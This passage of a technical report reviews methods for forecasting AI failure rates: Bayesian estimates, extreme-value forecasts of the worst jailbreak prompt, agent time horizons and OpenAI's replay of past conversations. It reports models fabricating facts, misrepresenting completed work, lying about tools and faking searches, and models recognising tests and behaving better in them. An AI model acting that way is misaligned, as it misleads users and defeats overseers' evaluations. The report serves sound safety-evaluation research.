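The assessor does not know μ or ν, so HIP-LLM gives each a probability distribution and updates both with the results from the whole domain. The assessor states only ranges for the parameters of these distributions. The program runs through many combinations of parameter values within the ranges and reports the lowest and highest curves. This is less strict than conservative Bayesian inference, which covers every prior consistent with the stated beliefs.

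Even choosing the ranges is tricky. In an example by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, an assessor expects a success rate between 0.8 and 0.9. They translate this into ranges of 8 to 18 for a parameter a and 2 to 4 for a parameter b, where the expected rate is a/(a + b). But a = 8 and b = 4 give 0.67, so the ranges allow expected rates below the assessor's minimum of 0.8.

Finally, HIP-LLM weights the subdomains by their share of use. The weights can be fixed numbers, or probability distributions if the operational profile is uncertain. HIP-LLM also uses the weighted success rate to calculate the chance that the language model will complete a given number of further tasks without a failure.

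The experiments used four public test sets and four models. Their weights came from the sizes of the test sets, which have nothing to do with how people use the models. These are the success rates for two of the models, with the last three rows calculated from the others:

| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Python tasks | 47.1% | 45.0% |
| Data science tasks | 42.0% | 49.3% |
| Yes/no reading questions | 90.9% | 90.0% |
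| School reading comprehension | 55.2% | 84.0% |
| Weighted by size of test set | 68% | 81% |
| MTTF | 3.1 tasks | 5.3 tasks |
| Chance of ten successes in a row | 2% | 12% |

The operational profile matters much more for GPT-4o than for Sonnet. If school reading comprehension rises from 10% to 90% of the reading questions, GPT-4o's success rate on all the reading questions falls from 87% to 59%, while Sonnet's falls from 89% to 85%.

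The experiments do not show that HIP-LLM predicts better than simpler methods. In a simulation with a true success rate of 0.586 and 1,900 test tasks, all the methods gave estimates within 0.017 of that rate, including one that started from a uniform prior. With 19,000 tasks, two of the three ranges that HIP-LLM gave for its median lie entirely outside its 90% intervals, so the ranges and the intervals cannot both be correct. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also put the chance of success on the next task at 0.80 to 0.87 for all four models, although their table implies about 0.68 for GPT-4o.

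HIP-LLM assumes that tasks are independent, which is reasonable if every task starts in a new chat. The assumption excludes agents that carry information from one task to the next. HIP-LLM also needs fairly many failures to be useful, but some failures are so rare that no ordinary test produces one.

### The worst prompt in a million

Developers may test a model on a thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions. If none of the thousand prompts causes a failure, the pfd could still be as high as 0.003, by the formula for failure-free testing. Jones and colleagues learn more from the same prompts by using each prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt that causes a failure once in a million attempts looks harmless in an ordinary test, but its failure rate suggests that prompts that fail somewhat more often probably exist.

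Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, says that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called Gumbel for the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

where p is a prompt's elicitation probability. The logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score then falls along a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Converting back from scores to probabilities gives the scaling law

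−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−c),

with constants C and c from the fitted line.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, or by a quarter, and under the scaling law it shrinks by another quarter with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

| Prompts | Failure probability of the worst one |
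|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 million | 0.003 |
| 1 billion | 0.09 |

A tester who sent the first 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see no failure.

Jones and colleagues tested the law on Anthropic models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 requests per substance, made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 of them, and compared each forecast with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could compute without generating any text.

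The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. The forecasts came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

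Larger probabilities were easier to forecast. When Jones and colleagues generated answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword, the forecasts were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average. They also asked whether any of many system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) would make a model choose, for example, the more power-seeking of two options. When no test prompt had made the model more likely than not to choose that option, the forecast probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve.

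The worst prompt matters most when an attacker needs only one success, but an MTTF depends on the average over all prompts. Over many prompts, the chance of at least one failure can be high even if each prompt rarely fails. Jones and colleagues also forecast this chance for up to 500,000 prompts from tests on 1,000, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. None of their experiments covers a change in the kind of prompt, but attackers who learn from failed attempts will send prompts from a different distribution. Going from a hundred thousand prompts to a billion also remains an extrapolation.

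### Do agents have a half-life?

An agent has many chances to go wrong on a long task. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives people and agents the same tasks and fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the time people need. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the human working time at which its curve predicts a 50% success rate.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of these curves. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured in human time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

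S(t) = 2^(−t/T),

where T is the 50% horizon. This is the constant failure rate from the beginning of this report, with an MTTF of T/ln 2. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes Monday's work half of the time completes both Monday's and Tuesday's a quarter of the time. A long chain of steps would produce such a curve if any one error ruined the task and the agent could not recover from it.

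The hypothesis gives a testable prediction for the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time:

T₈₀ = T × ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.322 × T.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered this ratio of 0.25 close enough to the constant-hazard prediction, given the noise. But METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on its original tasks. A constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

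An agent that fails too often on short tasks, relative to its success on long ones, seems to become more dependable as it goes along. However, Ord had already pointed out in a footnote that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would look the same. Suppose 30% of tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and the other 70% are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The success rate over all tasks is then

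S(t) = 0.3 × 2^(−t/20) + 0.7 × 2^(−t/600), with t in minutes.

This gives a success rate of 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 289 minutes, matching METR's measurements, although the hazard is constant within each task. Most of the early failures come from hard tasks. Among longer tasks, nearly all the successes are on easy ones, so the success curve falls more slowly.

Ord later changed his mind. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes him as writing in 2026 that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the hazard declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the horizon curves cannot support this conclusion either. METR fits the curve

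S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T)^β),

and whenever β is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly the same curve. So can a mixture in which the hazard rises within every task. The two horizons for Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.58, so they do not reveal whether its hazard rises, falls or stays the same.

### What a second run adds

Running the same task again provides the missing information. If a task has a constant hazard and a half-life of T, two independent runs both succeed with probability 2^(−t/T) × 2^(−t/T) = 2^(−2t/T), which is also the chance of completing one task that is twice as long. Because this holds for each task, it also holds for any mixture of half-lives that is the same at every task length. The 50% horizon for two successes in two runs should therefore be half the ordinary one, and for four successes in four runs it should be a quarter.

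Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the four-run horizon in METR's data was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one, averaged over models. Under a constant hazard it would be four times shorter, so repeated runs agree with each other more than a constant hazard would imply. If the cumulative hazard is proportional to tᵏ, the factor is 4^(1/k), which gives k ≈ 1.6. A k above 1 means that the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of what the horizon curve seemed to show.

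Runs of the same task may agree for other reasons, such as sharing a broken server when they start together, so Zhao also compared runs from different batches. For five leading models on METR's original tasks, the results were still evidence against a constant or falling hazard, but on the revised tasks the conclusion depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Human time may also be a loose measure of difficulty. If a task depends on one insight that an agent either always or never has, all of that agent's runs on it will agree, however the hazard changes over time. Zhao concludes that researchers need to vary the length of the same task to settle the question.

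The choice of model matters to anyone who needs a dependable agent. If the hazard is constant, Opus 4.5 should succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about four minutes. That length falls to 54 seconds under the mixture of easy and hard tasks, and to seven seconds under METR's type of curve. These last two estimates differ by a factor of about eight, although both models agree with both measured horizons. METR says in its paper that it has too little data to measure horizons confidently at success rates such as 95%.

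A horizon also can't be converted into running time. With a constant hazard and a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the MTTF would be about seven hours of human work, which might take the agent 20 minutes or all night. A faster computer would shorten the time until the agent's next failure without changing its horizon. The average covers only METR's tasks, which a script can score and which involve no other agents. A company whose work is different would have to measure the agent's failure rate on its own tasks.

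### Replaying last month's conversations

A developer with an earlier model in service can use its conversations to predict how often a new model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Graders then measure the share of new replies that show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and these shares are the forecasts. The paper compares them with the shares the same graders later find in actual use, for models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026.

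The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. Its predecessor GPT-5.2 had written the original replies.

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
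| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The forecast was almost exactly right about the threefold rise in lying about tools, but it underestimated calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. Calculator hacking happened 21 times as often as predicted, so its MTTF was 2,800 replies instead of the expected 59,000 or so.

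Adding up the rates of all kinds of misbehavior, except one that only records whether the model mentions being tested, gives a rough overall MTTF. If no reply shows two kinds at once, the forecast is 82 replies and the observed value is 69. This forecast is closer than most of the separate ones because some of their errors cancel. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 gives 84, which is nearly as accurate.

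Williams and colleagues found the same when they compared the methods formally. Replay beat the assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better on the 11 kinds whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer for eight. Over several releases, it also predicted the direction of such changes in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but that is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds are consistently a hundred times as common as others across models.

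The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. It then improved the procedure and replaced them with these forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The first set did not do significantly better than either the usual tests or the assumption of no change.

The main source of large errors was the replay software, which did not reproduce the live system exactly, rather than the operational profile. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again, the rates still differed from those in use. Without this mismatch between the replay software and the live system, which is probably fixable, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

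Rare failures are harder to find by replaying conversations. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. For GPT-5.4, a check of about 700,000 replies from actual use found no new kinds of misbehaviour. This rules out new kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000 replies, provided there were at most ten such kinds and the check never misses a kind that appears at least ten times.

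Replaying an agent's work raises a further difficulty because the new model may run commands that the old one never did. Running them on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the results of commands, with access to the original session and a copy of the code. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A third model, asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. The simulation therefore looked realistic to a similar model, but this is weaker evidence than a correct forecast of the agent's failures.

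OpenAI repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to test whether outsiders could make such predictions without access to OpenAI's own conversations. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, at least for ordinary chats with OpenAI's models.

### When the model can tell that it is a test

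Every method in this report assumes that a program handles an input the same way in testing as in use. A language model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The test results would then describe only its behaviour in tests.

Williams and colleagues measured how easily a model can tell a test from real use. They showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked which of the two each record came from. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the records from six groups of ordinary tests, 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed conversations. The signs of a test were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

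These percentages also give a minimum for D, the distance between testing and use that limits how much the pfd can rise, because D is at least as large as the difference in how often the model applies the label. For ordinary tests, D is at least 0.93, so the general limit on the pfd in use is useless. For replay, the difference is only 0.0026, though a better detector might find a larger one.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted or act on it. In tests for *scheming*, where a model secretly pursues aims of its own, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. Suppose testers run 3,000 such tests and see no failure, and the model always behaves well when it mentions the test. Only about 2,200 tests then provide evidence about its behaviour in use, and the upper limit on the probability of failure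 on demand (pfd) rises from 0.001 to 0.0014. If the model silently recognises 98.9% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only 33 are informative and the limit is 0.09. Making the tests harder to recognise would help much more than adding tests of the same kind.

### Forecasts and the decision to release

A developer could use a predicted failure rate to decide whether to release a model if it had set a maximum rate beforehand. Williams and colleagues say their estimates can inform the decision, but they do not specify a rate at which OpenAI would hold a model back. A forum post with the same title as their paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, calls replay "a complementary signal" alongside targeted tests, attempts to provoke bad behaviour and other checks.

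None of this shows that any release in 2026 was based on a predicted failure rate. The first GPT-5.4 forecasts were available in time to be considered, but the ones the team finally evaluated were not. If the limit for calculator hacking had been ten cases per 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would have passed with a forecast of 1.7, but users would have encountered 35 per 100,000.
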